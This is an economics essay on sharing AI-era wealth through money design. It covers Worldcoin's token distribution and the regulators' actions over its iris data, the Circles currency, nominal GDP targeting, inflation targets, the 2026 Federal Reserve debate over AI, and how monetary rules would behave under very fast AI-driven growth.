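### Ten billion tokens, a quarter of them for insiders

The project's white paper caps the supply at 10 billion tokens for 15 years. After that, the network's governance can allow inflation of up to 1.5 percent a year and decide who gets the new tokens, according to CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023). The values below use the November 5, 2026 price of 34 cents per token from EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Down 10.94% Over 24 Hours in Latest Market Data* (2026). The company Tools for Humanity builds the Orb.

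| Group | Share | Tokens | Value at $0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 75 percent | 7.5 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Investors in Tools for Humanity | 13.5 percent | 1.35 billion | $459 million |
| Development team | 9.8 percent | 980 million | $333 million |
| Tools for Humanity's reserve | 1.7 percent | 170 million | $58 million |

Before the launch, the company had planned to give insiders 20 percent instead of 25. Part of the community's share pays for running the network, so users do not receive all of it.

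The tokens are released over time, so the supply in circulation has grown quickly despite the cap. Fortune (2023) reported that this supply could not exceed 143 million at launch, with 43 million going to existing users and 100 million to trading firms outside the United States. By July 2026 about 3.8 billion were circulating. An analyst quoted in The Defiant's *Ongoing Unlocks Pressure WLD Despite Record Activity on World Chain* described the network as "fighting high levels of inflation".

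Daily releases fell from about 5.1 million tokens to 2.9 million on July 24, 2026. BeInCrypto reports that releases to the community halved to 1.6 million a day, while releases to investors and staff fell only from 1.9 million to 1.3 million. Investors and staff therefore receive 45 percent of the tokens now being released. If all the released tokens enter circulation, the circulating supply will grow by about 28 percent in a year, compared with 0.8 percent for Bitcoin.

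### What an equal share would be worth

If the community's 7.5 billion tokens went equally to 8 billion people, each would get 0.94 tokens, worth 32 cents. In countries that allowed it, a verified user could claim 25 tokens at launch, about 27 times an equal share. Those 25 tokens were worth $69 at the launch-day price of $2.76 and about $275 at the peak in March 2024, when WLD reached nearly $11, according to Blockport's *Worldcoin to Cut Daily WLD Unlocks 43% on July 24* (2026). In November 2026 they were worth $8.50.

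Insiders' 2.5 billion tokens were worth $850 million at the November price. If 1,000 people shared them equally, each would have $850,000. Some outside buyers also have large holdings. Eightco, a listed company that also owns a stake in OpenAI, held 302 million tokens in July 2026, as many as the equal shares of 322 million people.

A higher price would make everyone's share worth more without making the division more equal. Suppose WLD replaced all other money and people wanted to hold 20 percent of world output in it, as in the earlier Bitcoin example. The tokens would be worth $24 trillion, or $2,400 each. An equal share would be a one-time payment of $2,250, and insiders would hold $6 trillion. Unlike a sovereign wealth fund, the network would own no businesses whose profits it could pay out afterwards.

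### Late joiners and people not yet born

At 25 tokens each, the community's tokens would run out after 300 million people, so the network has to give later members less. BeInCrypto counted 3.3 billion tokens in circulation in April 2026. At the pace their tokens are released, investors and staff could have supplied at most about 1.2 billion of these, so at least 2.1 billion, or 28 percent of the community's share, had already been released. By July the project had verified about 0.2 percent of the world's people.

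The World Foundation, the nonprofit that manages the community's tokens, has sold some of them to investors to fund the project. In early 2026 it sold about 240 million tokens for $65 million, or about 27 cents each. The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026) reports that the foundation raised another $52.5 million in July from buyers who agreed not to sell their tokens for a year. These sales may help the network reach more people, but they leave fewer tokens to give out.

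Smaller grants could still be fair if the price rose as fast as membership, since half as many tokens at twice the price are worth just as much. But Worldcoin launched with only about 2 million members, so by the time it reached 8 billion, the price would have to rise from $2.76 to about $11,000. Each newcomer would then get tokens worth $69, while insiders' tokens would be worth about $28 trillion. In practice, membership grew roughly ninefold and the price fell by 88 percent.

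The alternatives are to create new tokens or take some from existing holders. If M is the number of tokens people hold and N the number of members, giving each newcomer the current average holding requires

ΔM / M = ΔN / N

Here ΔM is the number of tokens the network creates and ΔN is the number of newcomers. If membership doubles, the supply has to double. With a fixed supply, existing members would have to give up half their tokens. Even after everyone on Earth had joined, births would require the supply to grow by about 1.6 percent a year.

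The inflation clause allows almost exactly that. A rate of 1.5 percent would create 150 million tokens in the first year, and about 130 million babies are born annually, so each could get 1.15 tokens. But the clause doesn't reserve any tokens for them, and it can't take effect before July 2038. Only adults can register with an Orb, so today's 2.4 billion children would also join late. Children whose parents own tokens may inherit some, which would pass on the inequality among today's holders.

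### What people use it for

Eightco reports that more than 18 million people had verified themselves at an Orb by July 2026, and that 39 million had joined the network in some form. These figures deserve some caution because Eightco profits if the price of WLD rises.

Most of the new uses are for the identity check. In April 2026, Eightco (2026) listed the video service Zoom, the dating app Tinder and the document-signing company Docusign among the companies adopting it, and also listed a tool for proving that a verified human operates an AI agent. In October, the project launched tools to help banks detect fraud (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). That month it also made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but people must still visit an Orb to prove that they are unique humans (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for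 Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

A person can prove to Tinder that they are human without owning any WLD, so the identity system could succeed while the token stayed cheap. Like bitcoin, WLD is too volatile for setting wages or debts. EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Slides 13.44% to $0.4669 in Latest Snapshot* (2026) reports a fall from 59 cents on October 20 to 47 cents four days later. By November 5, the price was down to 34 cents.

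### Regulators and the iris data

Authorities in many countries have restricted the project, mostly because of how it collects and keeps biometric data.

| Date | Authority | Order |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Kenya's government | Suspended registration |
| March 2024 | Spain's data protection agency | Banned data collection for up to three months |
| May 2024 | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | Told the project to stop scanning faces and irises |
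| December 2024 | Bavaria's data protection authority | Required a deletion procedure that complies with EU law |
| January 2025 | Brazil's data protection authority | Banned payment for iris scans |
| May 2025 | Kenya's High Court | Ordered deletion of Kenyans' biometric data |
| November 2025 | Thailand's data protection regulator | Ordered deletion of iris data from 1.2 million people |

Brazil's order is the most damaging to the idea of a token for every human. The regulator reasoned that a payment can pressure people, especially poor people, into giving up data they can never change, so their consent would not be free. A larger payment would make the token more useful for sharing wealth, but it would also strengthen this objection.

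Deletion is difficult for a different reason. Unless the network keeps some trace of a person's iris code, that person can register again and collect a second grant, but keeping a trace means they have not fully left the system.

World replies that it gives people tokens for joining a network and does not buy their biometric data. It says the Orb deletes its photographs by default and that nobody has to provide a name. Since 2024 the project has split iris codes into encrypted pieces held by separate organisations, none of which can read a code alone. World argues that this makes the data anonymous. It appealed against the Bavarian order and accused Spain's regulator of bypassing EU procedures, under which Bavaria's authority was leading the case.

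These safeguards have improved since launch, when users could choose to let Worldcoin store their images. In *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, the cryptographer Matthew Green found it "a little weird" that the project offered this option if it had no plans for the data.

### Who controls the tokens and the test of personhood

The World Foundation's directors decide how to use the community's tokens, including the size of grants and how many tokens to sell. The foundation has said it wants to give users more control over time, and has suggested combining votes by token holders with one vote per verified person.

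The choice between these voting systems could decide what happens to late joiners. If each token carries a vote, Eightco has as many votes as 12 million people with 25 tokens each, and large holders have reason to reject inflation that dilutes their share. If each person has one vote, members who hold few tokens could approve new tokens and share them equally. People who have not yet registered would have no vote under either system.

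Insiders can also agree to change their own release schedule. In July 2024, shortly before their first tokens became available, most of them agreed to have their tokens released over five years instead of three. ForkLog reports that this cut the number of tokens due to reach the market each day from about 3.3 million to 2 million, and that the price rose by more than 34 percent within a day. Other holders gained from the change but had no power to require it.

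Tools for Humanity designs the Orb and the software that checks whether two irises match, and it decides where to send Orbs. These choices affect who can claim a grant. The company has also had to cut costs, and TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports layoffs in June 2026. Users who disliked its decisions could fork the token, but they could not take the registry of irises with them.

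### Circles: new money for every member, and a charge on old balances

Circles, a smaller cryptocurrency project that began in 2020, avoids the late joiner problem by never finishing its distribution. Under its current rules, each member can create one new token an hour, or about 8,766 a year, as an issuance dividend. All balances shrink by 7 percent a year through a charge called demurrage, which acts as a tax on holding money.

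A member who neither spends nor receives anything else has the following balance after t years:

120,800 × (1 − 0.93^t)

The balance approaches 120,800 tokens, where the yearly charge cancels out the new tokens. Someone who joins today reaches 52 percent of that level in ten years and 89 percent in thirty, the same as a founding member would. A holder with 1.2 million tokens loses about 84,000 a year to the charge and receives fewer than 9,000 new ones, so early wealth shrinks unless its owner keeps earning more.

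Circles relies on trust between members instead of iris scans. Each member issues a personal version of the token, and others accept it only if they trust that member or can trade it through a chain of people who trust one another. A cheat can open 100 accounts but can't buy anything with their tokens until a real member trusts one of the accounts. This system protects privacy, but people with few connections may find that nobody accepts their money.

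The charge also gives people a reason to keep their savings in something else, which lowers demand for the token and the value of the dividend. Finding shops that accept Circles has been hard too. In a Berlin pilot, the organisers encouraged businesses to accept them by offering to exchange them for euros, so part of the money's value came from a subsidy rather than from the issuing rule.

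## Letting prices fall with productivity: the nominal GDP target

Bitcoin and Worldcoin limit the number of coins, so their price drops when people want to hold fewer of them. A nominal GDP target fixes the path of total spending instead. The central bank creates more money when people spend it slowly and less when they spend it quickly, and lets prices adjust to changes in productivity. If the rule works, prices fall when the economy produces more, as they mostly did from 1873 to 1896, but a shortage of money doesn't push them down.

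### Selgin's productivity norm

In *Less Than Zero* (1997), the economist George Selgin argued for a "productivity norm", under which prices follow the cost of producing goods. If a better machine makes shoes cheaper to produce, shoe prices should fall, and the central bank should not create money to raise other prices in compensation. If a war or a failed harvest makes goods scarce, prices should rise. US productivity grew by about 2 percent a year from 1948 to 1976, so consumer prices would have roughly halved under the norm, but they nearly tripled.

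A central bank could apply the norm by choosing how fast total spending should grow. Selgin described two versions. Under a labour productivity norm, spending grows as fast as the amount of work people do. If the workforce grows by 1 percent and output per worker by 2 percent, spending grows by 1 percent, prices fall by about 2 percent and the average money wage stays the same. Under a total factor productivity norm, spending grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of labour and capital, so prices fall only if the economy gets more out of the same workers and machines. Selgin expected prices to fall by 1 to 3 percent a year in normal times, depending on the measure. He leaned towards the total factor version, partly as a compromise with the stable prices that most economists wanted.

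Transformative AI would make this choice much more important. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, output grows because firms add machines that replace workers, while each machine stays as productive as before. Total factor productivity does not rise, so a total factor norm would keep prices stable however fast output grew. With a constant workforce, a labour productivity norm would hold spending constant, so prices would fall as fast as output grew.

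Selgin also thinks that keeping prices stable while costs fall can feed financial booms. To stop prices from falling, the central bank has to create money, usually by buying bonds, which pushes interest rates down. Between 1922 and 1929, US prices barely changed while real income per person rose by 28 percent. Profits at 99 industrial companies rose from $416 million in 1924 to $1,065 million in 1929, but total wages rose by only about 6 percent between 1923 and 1929. Selgin blames this policy for the stock market boom and the crash of 1929, but he blames it much less for the length of the Depression that followed. The figures fit that account, but new technology could have raised profits and share prices under any monetary rule.

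### A 4 percent spending target with 6 percent growth

David Beckworth, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, has applied Selgin's rule to AI. In 2011 he recommended it on his blog, Macro Market Musings, for an economy where robots cause very fast growth. Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes a newer, milder example from Beckworth, in which AI raises output by 6 percent a year and the central bank keeps total spending growing at 4 percent. Prices then fall by about 2 percent a year (1.04/1.06 = 0.981).

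The table compares this with a 2 percent inflation target. It assumes that velocity, employment and the labour share do not change, and uses the US monetary base of $5.3 trillion.

| Change in one year | 2 percent inflation target | 4 percent spending target |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | +8.1 percent | +4.0 percent |
| Prices | +2.0 percent | −1.9 percent |
| Average money wage | +8.1 percent | +4.0 percent |
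| Average real wage | +6.0 percent | +6.0 percent |
| What a fixed money pension buys | −2.0 percent | +1.9 percent |
| New base money | $430 billion | $210 billion |

The spending target therefore still leaves the issuer about half as much seigniorage as the inflation target does. A fixed money supply would leave none, and prices would fall by 5.7 percent.

The central bank would also correct its mistakes. If spending starts at 100, the path runs to 104 after one year and 108.2 after two. If spending reaches only 102 in the first year, the central bank aims for 6 percent growth in the second to return to the path. It also offsets changes in velocity, which Bitcoin's software cannot do. If people spend money 5 percent more slowly, the central bank raises the money supply by 9.5 percent instead of 4 (1.04/0.95 = 1.095).

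Officials or legislators could change the path at any time, just as they can change an inflation target. Selgin preferred a system that would depend less on their judgement. Private banks would issue their own banknotes, with no legal reserve requirements, and would need base money only to pay one another. Suppose they need 1 coin of base money for every 100 coins their customers spend. A fixed base of 5 coins then supports 500 coins of spending. If spending rises to 520, banks need 5.2 coins, so they lend less until spending falls back to 500.

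This arrangement would turn a fixed monetary base into roughly fixed spending, but only if banks' need for reserves stayed steady. That need rose in the early 1930s, when American depositors rushed to withdraw cash. People in Selgin's system would mostly use private banknotes, but they might still demand base money if they stopped trusting the banks.

### One price change or a hundred

To change a price, a firm may have to print new menus, pay workers to replace shelf labels or spend time deciding what to charge. Economists call the money and time this takes menu costs. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin explains why these costs matter using the example of a town of 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive.

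Suppose 100 firms each charge 100 coins, and one of them can now make its product at half the cost. Its price should halve relative to the others. If the central bank keeps total spending constant, that firm charges 50 coins, no other firm changes its price, and the average price falls to 99.5. To keep the average at 100, the central bank has to create money until the other 99 firms raise their prices to 100.50 coins and the productive firm charges 50.25. Relative prices are the same in both cases, but keeping the average stable requires 100 price changes instead of one. Selgin had made the same point with an example of 1,000 goods and three kinds of input, where price stability requires 1,003 price changes.

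Caratelli and Halperin (2025), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs*, turned this argument into a formal model. In its simplest version, households' choices lead to two conditions:

PC = M and W = M

If the money supply M stays constant, so do the money wage W and total spending PC, the price level times consumption. A firm's cost per unit is W/A, where A is its productivity. With W constant, only a firm whose productivity has changed has a reason to change its price.

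The standard model in monetary economics implies the opposite policy because it assumes that firms can change prices only at random times. When one sector becomes more productive, some of its firms cut prices while others are stuck with the old ones, so customers buy too much from the firms that happened to cut. This waste grows faster than the price gap, so the central bank does better to cause small gaps in every sector than to leave a large gap in one. If firms instead face menu costs, which are the same for a small price change as for a large one, it is better to have fewer changes.

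Caratelli and Halperin also built a larger model to match US data. In that model, switching from stable inflation to stable money wages benefited households as much as a 0.32 percent increase in consumption, or about $190 a year for a household that spends $60,000. This gain is worthwhile but tiny compared with the wealth that transformative AI could create.

The argument is weaker if AI makes every firm more productive at once. If all 100 firms can produce at half the cost, constant spending forces them all to cut their prices, while a stable price level lets them keep their prices unchanged and pay higher wages. Karadi, Nakov and colleagues find that strict price stability is the best response to an economy-wide change in productivity, even with menu costs. Selgin accepted this exception but thought it rare, because productivity never seems to grow at the same rate everywhere. AI would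 probably affect industries unevenly too. But if it changed costs in nearly all of them, nearly every price would have to change under either rule, and a spending target would save little more than the cost of changing wages. Electronic shelf labels and automated pricing would reduce the saving further.

AI could also make stable wages and stable spending different targets, though they are the same in the simple model. Suppose the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent over five years, as in the most extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues. If spending grew at 4 percent a year, total money wages would fall by 9 percent over the period. Keeping them constant would require spending to grow by 5.9 percent a year, so the central bank would have to choose between stabilising wages and stabilising spending.

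### How the target divides risk between borrowers and lenders

Falling prices make a fixed debt harder to repay, but a borrower whose income buys more can afford to repay more. Selgin credits Samuel Bailey with making this argument in 1837. Koenig (2011), in *Monetary Policy, Financial Stability, and the Distribution of Risk*, developed it into a model in which next year's output is uncertain and all debts are fixed in money. A stable price level makes borrowers bear most of that uncertainty, while a spending target divides it between borrowers and lenders.

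For example, a borrower produces 100 baskets of goods, sells them for one coin each and owes 40 coins. The table shows how many baskets the borrower keeps and how many the lender can buy with the repayment.

| Change in output | Stable prices: borrower | Stable prices: lender | Stable spending: borrower | Stable spending: lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Falls 20 percent for everyone | 40 | 40 | 48 | 32 |
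| Rises 30 percent for everyone | 90 | 40 | 78 | 52 |
| Rises 30 percent for everyone except the borrower | 60 | 40 | 48 | 52 |

When output falls for everyone and prices are kept stable, the lender loses nothing and the borrower loses a third of what they had left after repaying the loan. If total spending is kept stable instead, both lose 20 percent, so borrowers are less likely to default in a bad year. In return, lenders get a share of the gains in a good year.

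Koenig tested this with the share of US bank loans on which borrowers had fallen behind. This share tended to rise when nominal GDP grew less than forecasters had expected, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with only −0.10 for unexpected inflation. This supports Koenig's view that borrowers struggle when their money incomes fall short of expectations, whatever happens to prices. But some of the correlation could arise because people who cannot repay their loans also spend less, which lowers nominal GDP growth.

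Koenig's argument assumes that borrowers' incomes rise and fall with the whole economy's. The last row of the table drops that assumption by having the borrower produce as much as before while AI makes everyone else more productive. Stable prices would leave this borrower no worse off, but under stable spending they lose 12 baskets to the lender. A worker with a mortgage and a wage that AI is holding down would be in the same position. A spending target would protect such people well in an ordinary recession but badly in an AI boom that didn't raise their incomes.

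The central bank would also have to announce the path well in advance. Koenig notes that private debts outside the financial sector last three to five years on average, so the target should not change with each new forecast over that time.

### The case for a positive inflation target

Most central banks in rich countries aim for inflation of about 2 percent, partly because higher inflation raises normal interest rates and so leaves more room to cut them. Central banks cut rates in a recession to encourage spending, but they cannot go far below zero. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (Opatrny, Opatrny and colleagues, 2026) cites US simulations in which rates are stuck at this floor as much as a third of the time if normal rates are around 3 percent. Laurence Ball, one of the economists the paper cites, has proposed a 4 percent inflation target to leave more room for cuts.

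This objection is weaker when prices fall because of rapid growth. People who expect to be much richer next year save less today, so lenders can charge more. A standard formula for the real interest rate r is:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is growth in consumption per person, and σ is people's willingness to move spending between years. If σ is 1, an extra percentage point of growth raises the real interest rate by one point. Under a spending target, the extra growth also lowers inflation by one point, so the nominal interest rate stays the same.

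With ρ at 1 percent and no population growth, Beckworth's example gives a real interest rate of 7 percent and a nominal rate of 5 percent. If output grew by only 2 percent a year, the real rate would be 3 percent, prices would rise by 2 percent and the nominal rate would still be 5 percent. Halperin says the best microeconomic estimates put σ below 1, at about 0.7 in his own work. If so, faster growth would raise nominal rates and leave more room to cut them. Musalem (2026) notes in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that AI could instead push real interest rates down if it displaced workers and made incomes more unequal.

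Another argument for inflation is that employers rarely cut money wages. If a job becomes less valuable, a wage freeze with 2 percent inflation reduces its real pay without a cut in money wages. In the comments on Beckworth's 2011 post, Andy Harless argued that spending should grow considerably faster than labour and capital to avoid unnecessary unemployment. Another commenter replied that this reasoning sets no obvious limit on inflation. If the right change in real pay ranged from −10 to +10 percent across jobs, avoiding every wage cut would take 10 percent inflation in an economy with constant productivity.

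Beckworth questioned whether workers would still insist on rising money wages once they were used to falling prices. They might, since many workers in the late nineteenth century did not see cheaper goods as compensation for lower money wages. His 4 percent path would let the average money wage rise if the labour share held up, but workers in jobs that AI does cheaply could still face large pay cuts.

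Another advantage of the 2 percent target is that people already know it. Someone who borrows expecting 2 percent inflation and gets 2 percent deflation owes 49 percent more in real terms after ten years than they planned. Beckworth's path would soften this. Its 4 percent spending growth is about what 2 percent inflation and 2 percent real growth produce together, so the average borrower's money income would grow roughly as expected. But nominal GDP would be harder for the public to follow, because statisticians publish it quarterly and revise it later, while people see prices whenever they shop.

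### Estimates of the best inflation rate, and Friedman's rule

Opatrny and colleagues collected 777 estimates of the best long-run inflation rate from 116 studies. The average was 0.6 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1 percent. Results from typical models therefore support lower inflation than central banks aim for, but not steady deflation.

The answer depends heavily on what each model includes. The table shows how some assumptions change the estimate when the others are held constant.

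| Assumption in the model | Change in best inflation rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Friedman's rule is the benchmark | −3.3 |
| People need cash to buy things | −1.5 |
| Productivity changes unexpectedly | −1.3 |
| Employers find it hard to cut money wages | +1.4 |
| Costs rise for reasons other than productivity | +1.7 |

Milton Friedman proposed his rule in 1969, arguing that people hold too little money if holding it means giving up interest. Kiayias and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to cryptocurrencies. Money costs almost nothing to create, so Friedman wanted to lower the nominal interest rate to zero, which would make holding cash free as well. Under his rule, if safe bonds earn a real return of 3 percent, prices should fall by about 3 percent a year.

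Selgin's norm closes only part of the gap between the returns on cash and bonds. In his example, a £10,000 machine produces £500 of goods a year, a return of 5 percent. Better designs then raise its output by 4 percent a year, which raises the real return to 9.2 percent. With stable prices, cash earns no real return, while bonds earn the full 9.2 percent. If prices fall with productivity, cash gains about 4 percent a year, still 5 points less than bonds. Closing the rest of the gap would require prices to fall by about 8 percent a year and total spending to shrink by about 5 percent. Selgin doubted that this was worth the trouble of cutting wages and other incomes.

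Opatrny and colleagues warn against treating 0.6 percent as a new target. Official price indices may overstate inflation by missing improvements in quality, or understate it by giving too little weight to housing. About 85 percent of the estimates use US data, so they mostly describe an economy growing at 2 or 3 percent a year. They provide little evidence about how much deflation would suit an economy growing much faster because of AI.

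### The dispute at the Federal Reserve in 2026

Before Kevin Warsh became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, he argued, along with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Fed governor Stephen Miran, that AI would make production cheaper and so justify lower interest rates. The economist Paul Krugman disagreed in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*. He pointed out that nobody yet knew how much AI would raise productivity, while demand from data centres was already driving up electricity prices and had helped to triple the price of memory chips.

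Inflation then rose. Consumer prices were 3.7 percent higher in September than a year earlier, and the Fed raised interest rates that month for the first time since 2023, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). The war with Iran, which had cut oil supplies since February, was part of the cause. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that several Fed policymakers also blamed AI construction for raising the prices of chips, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

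Warsh partly came round to this view. In October he said AI was raising demand before it raised supply, and promised to contain inflation. In a November speech on AI, he warned of job losses and a possible fall in share prices but did not mention inflation.

St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) shows how AI could raise inflation first and lower it later. In its model, people learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. Households start spending their future income and firms start investing, but the economy can't yet produce more, so prices rise. The outcome then depends on the Fed and on whether the forecast was right:

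- If the Fed raises interest rates at first and the gains arrive, inflation falls back towards 2 percent and the Fed can cut rates.
- If the Fed holds rates constant and the gains arrive, inflation stays above target, because faster productivity growth also raises the interest rate needed to keep prices stable.
- If the gains never arrive, growth drops sharply while inflation stays high.

Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, used this reasoning in May to argue against relying on future productivity. His staff estimated a 25 percent chance that the US economy was already in a period of fast productivity growth. In the 1970s the Fed overestimated productivity growth, and inflation rose out of control. In the 1990s productivity growth did speed up. The Fed avoided raising rates then, but it kept its main rate above 5 percent while underlying inflation fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent.

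Even if AI eventually lowers inflation, interest rates may need to be higher. Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November that lasting productivity growth would make firms want to borrow and invest more. Halperin also expects higher rates, because people who expect to be richer save less. The real interest rate on 30-year US government debt was 2.75 percent in late March 2026, the highest in at least 20 years but far lower than it would be if investors expected explosive growth soon. Higher US rates would also raise rates in other countries. Halperin warns that this could cause debt crises where AI raises growth less, as high US rates helped cause them in Latin America in the 1980s.

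The evidence from 2026 is against early rate cuts, but it can't show how AI will affect prices once it raises output across the economy. A nominal GDP target would let the Fed respond without first predicting that effect. The Fed would raise rates if the investment boom pushed total spending above its target path, but would let scarce oil raise the price level. If AI later made goods cheaper, the Fed would let prices fall instead of cutting rates to bring inflation back up to 2 percent.

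### Whether falling prices share the gains automatically

Beckworth told Jang that letting prices fall would be a simpler way to share AI's benefits than taxing the growth it produces. Nobody would have to collect money or decide who should get it, because cheaper goods would benefit everyone who bought them.

Falling prices benefit people whose money incomes are fixed, such as a pensioner without inflation adjustments, and anyone who holds cash. The choice of target matters less for most workers. In Beckworth's example, the average real wage rises by 6 percent a year under either target, because faster wage growth makes up for inflation. Falling prices deliver that gain in a different form but do not add to it. They can help workers whose employers are slow to raise pay, at least until the next pay negotiation.

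Prices also have to fall when costs do, and Jang points out that this depends on competition. Suppose a product costs 80 coins to make and sells for 100, and AI halves the cost to 40. If competition keeps the markup at 25 percent, the price falls to 50. If the AI company has driven out its rivals and can charge two and a half times its costs, the price stays at 100 and its profit rises from 20 coins to 60. Jang probably overstates the problem in expecting prices not to fall at all, because even a monopolist often gains by cutting prices when costs fall, since it sells more. But the owners would still keep much more of the gain than under competition. A nominal GDP target would keep total spending on its target path in both cases, but it wouldn't affect how much of that spending became profit.

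Uneven productivity growth also limits the benefit. Jang argues that in rich countries, much cheaper education and entertainment would outweigh slightly more expensive food and housing. Suppose food and housing prices rise by 20 percent while everything else becomes 60 percent cheaper. A household that spends half its budget on food and housing then pays 20 percent less for the same purchases, but one that spends 90 percent on them pays 12 percent more.

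Lost wages are the most serious limit on sharing wealth through lower prices. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, a worker produces a fixed number of baskets, and no employer will pay more than those baskets are worth. If the price of a basket halves, so does the money wage. The economy could produce ten times as much while the worker could still buy only the same number of baskets. Jang concludes that falling prices would have to be combined with other policies to ensure that everyone has an income.

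Halperin similarly concludes that good monetary policy can keep an AI transition from going worse than it has to, but that redistribution should be done through taxes and public spending. In March 2026 he announced a paper, "Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity", which he hoped to release that summer, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

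## How the money rules would perform at 3, 10 and 30 percent growth

Under Beckworth's 4 percent spending target, prices fall slowly when output grows by 6 percent a year. If output grew by 30 percent a year, prices would fall almost as fast as under a fixed money supply. The table shows how much average prices would change in one year under four rules, assuming constant velocity.

| Rule | 3 percent growth | 10 percent growth | 30 percent growth |
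|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed money supply | −2.9 percent | −9.1 percent | −23.1 percent |
| Gold stock growing 2 percent a year | −1.0 percent | −7.3 percent | −21.5 percent |
| 4 percent nominal GDP target | +1.0 percent | −5.5 percent | −20.0 percent |
| 2 percent inflation target | +2.0 percent | +2.0 percent | +2.0 percent |

If total spending grows at rate m and output at rate g, the price level is multiplied by (1 + m)/(1 + g) each year. At 3 percent growth, the choice of rule determines whether prices rise or fall. At 30 percent, the first three rules all produce deflation of 20 to 23 percent a year, because 2 or 4 percent more spending matters little when output grows much faster. After five years, prices would be 73 percent lower with a fixed supply, 70 percent lower with gold and 67 percent lower with the spending target.

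The inflation target gives a different result at 30 percent growth, but total spending would have to grow by 32.6 percent a year, and a central bank could easily miss that rate. If officials expected 10 percent growth, they would aim for spending to grow by 12.2 percent, and prices would fall by 14 percent if output grew by 30 percent instead. The central bank could correct the error later, but borrowers and employers would already have gone through a year of deflation.

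The table describes a boom that has already raised output. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, warns that AI could push prices up first if firms become less efficient while they reorganise their work.

### Currency boards: a boom at home or abroad

A currency board has no row in the table because its result depends on which country is booming. Suppose the boom is at home, the anchor country keeps inflation at 2 percent, and traded goods and local services each make up half of spending. AI raises output per worker by 30 percent in traded goods and by 10 percent in services. If pay keeps up with productivity, exporters raise wages by 32.6 percent, and service firms have to match them to keep their staff. Service prices then rise by 20.5 percent and average prices by 11 percent.

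If AI improves services more than traded goods, so that the two productivity figures are swapped, pay rises by 12.2 percent, service prices fall by 14 percent and average prices fall by 6 percent. Hong Kong's early inflation under its dollar link resembled the case where traded goods improve more, but software that does office work could improve services more.

A boom in the anchor country is more dangerous, because its falling prices would spread to firms whose output had not grown. An inflation target in the anchor country would prevent this, but the board would still import the anchor's interest rates. Silicon Continent's *r without g* describes the danger to countries that face higher interest rates because of AI growth elsewhere but don't share in the productivity gains. If a government owes 60 percent of GDP, a rise of 10 percentage points in its interest rate eventually costs it another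 6 percent of GDP a year.

### Why expected growth raises real interest rates

People save less when they expect to be richer, and firms borrow more to buy machines that have become more profitable. Households can't all spend next year's output today, so interest rates rise until enough of them are willing to wait.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to predict very high real interest rates before transformative AI. With the standard formula r = ρ + g/σ, growth of 30 percent implies a real rate of 31 percent if ρ (impatience) is 1 percent and σ (willingness to move spending between years) is 1. They also expect high rates if people fear that AI will cause human extinction, because people would then have less reason to save.

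Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, reaches a similar result from the side of production. In an economy run by machines, the real interest rate is

r = A − δ

where A is the output of one machine, measured in machines per year, and δ is the share of machines that wear out. If owners reinvest a share s of output, the stock of machines grows at sA − δ, so the interest rate exceeds growth by (1 − s)A. For example, if A is 0.5, δ is 0.15 and owners reinvest 90 percent, output grows by 30 percent and the real interest rate is 35 percent. In this model the interest rate stays above growth as long as owners consume something.

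The evidence supports a weaker link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues compared long-term growth forecasts for up to 89 countries with real interest rates, which they measured using inflation-linked bonds and inflation forecasts. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about 0.5 points on average. Growth forecasts explained no more than a tenth of the changes in rates, though errors in measuring expectations may have made the link look weaker than it is.

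### When the zero floor would bind

Under a fixed money supply, lenders gain from falling prices as well as from interest. Suppose someone lends one coin for a year at a nominal rate i. With constant velocity, each coin in the repayment buys 1 + g times as much as before, so the lender's real return r satisfies

(1 + i)(1 + g) = 1 + r

The nominal interest rate is therefore (1 + r)/(1 + g) − 1, or roughly the real rate r minus the growth rate g. A coin kept at home also gains value at rate g, so nobody would lend at a negative nominal rate. This zero floor on nominal rates binds only when full employment requires a real rate below the growth rate.

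The next table applies the formula with ρ at 1 percent. Halperin estimates σ at about 0.7, while a value of 1.9 matches the average regression result.

| Growth | Assumption | Real rate | Nominal rate needed with fixed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | σ = 0.7 | 44 percent | +10.7 percent |
| 30 percent | σ = 1 | 31 percent | +0.8 percent |
| 30 percent | σ = 1.9 | 17 percent | −10 percent |
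| 11 percent | Workers get little of the growth | About 0 | −10 percent |

In the third row, savers could earn a real return of 30 percent by holding their coins. Firms whose investments earned 17 percent would be unable to borrow, and people would spend less. Weaker demand would then add to a deflation that began with rising productivity. A 4 percent spending target would raise the nominal rate by about 4 percentage points in each case, which is too little to help in the last two rows.

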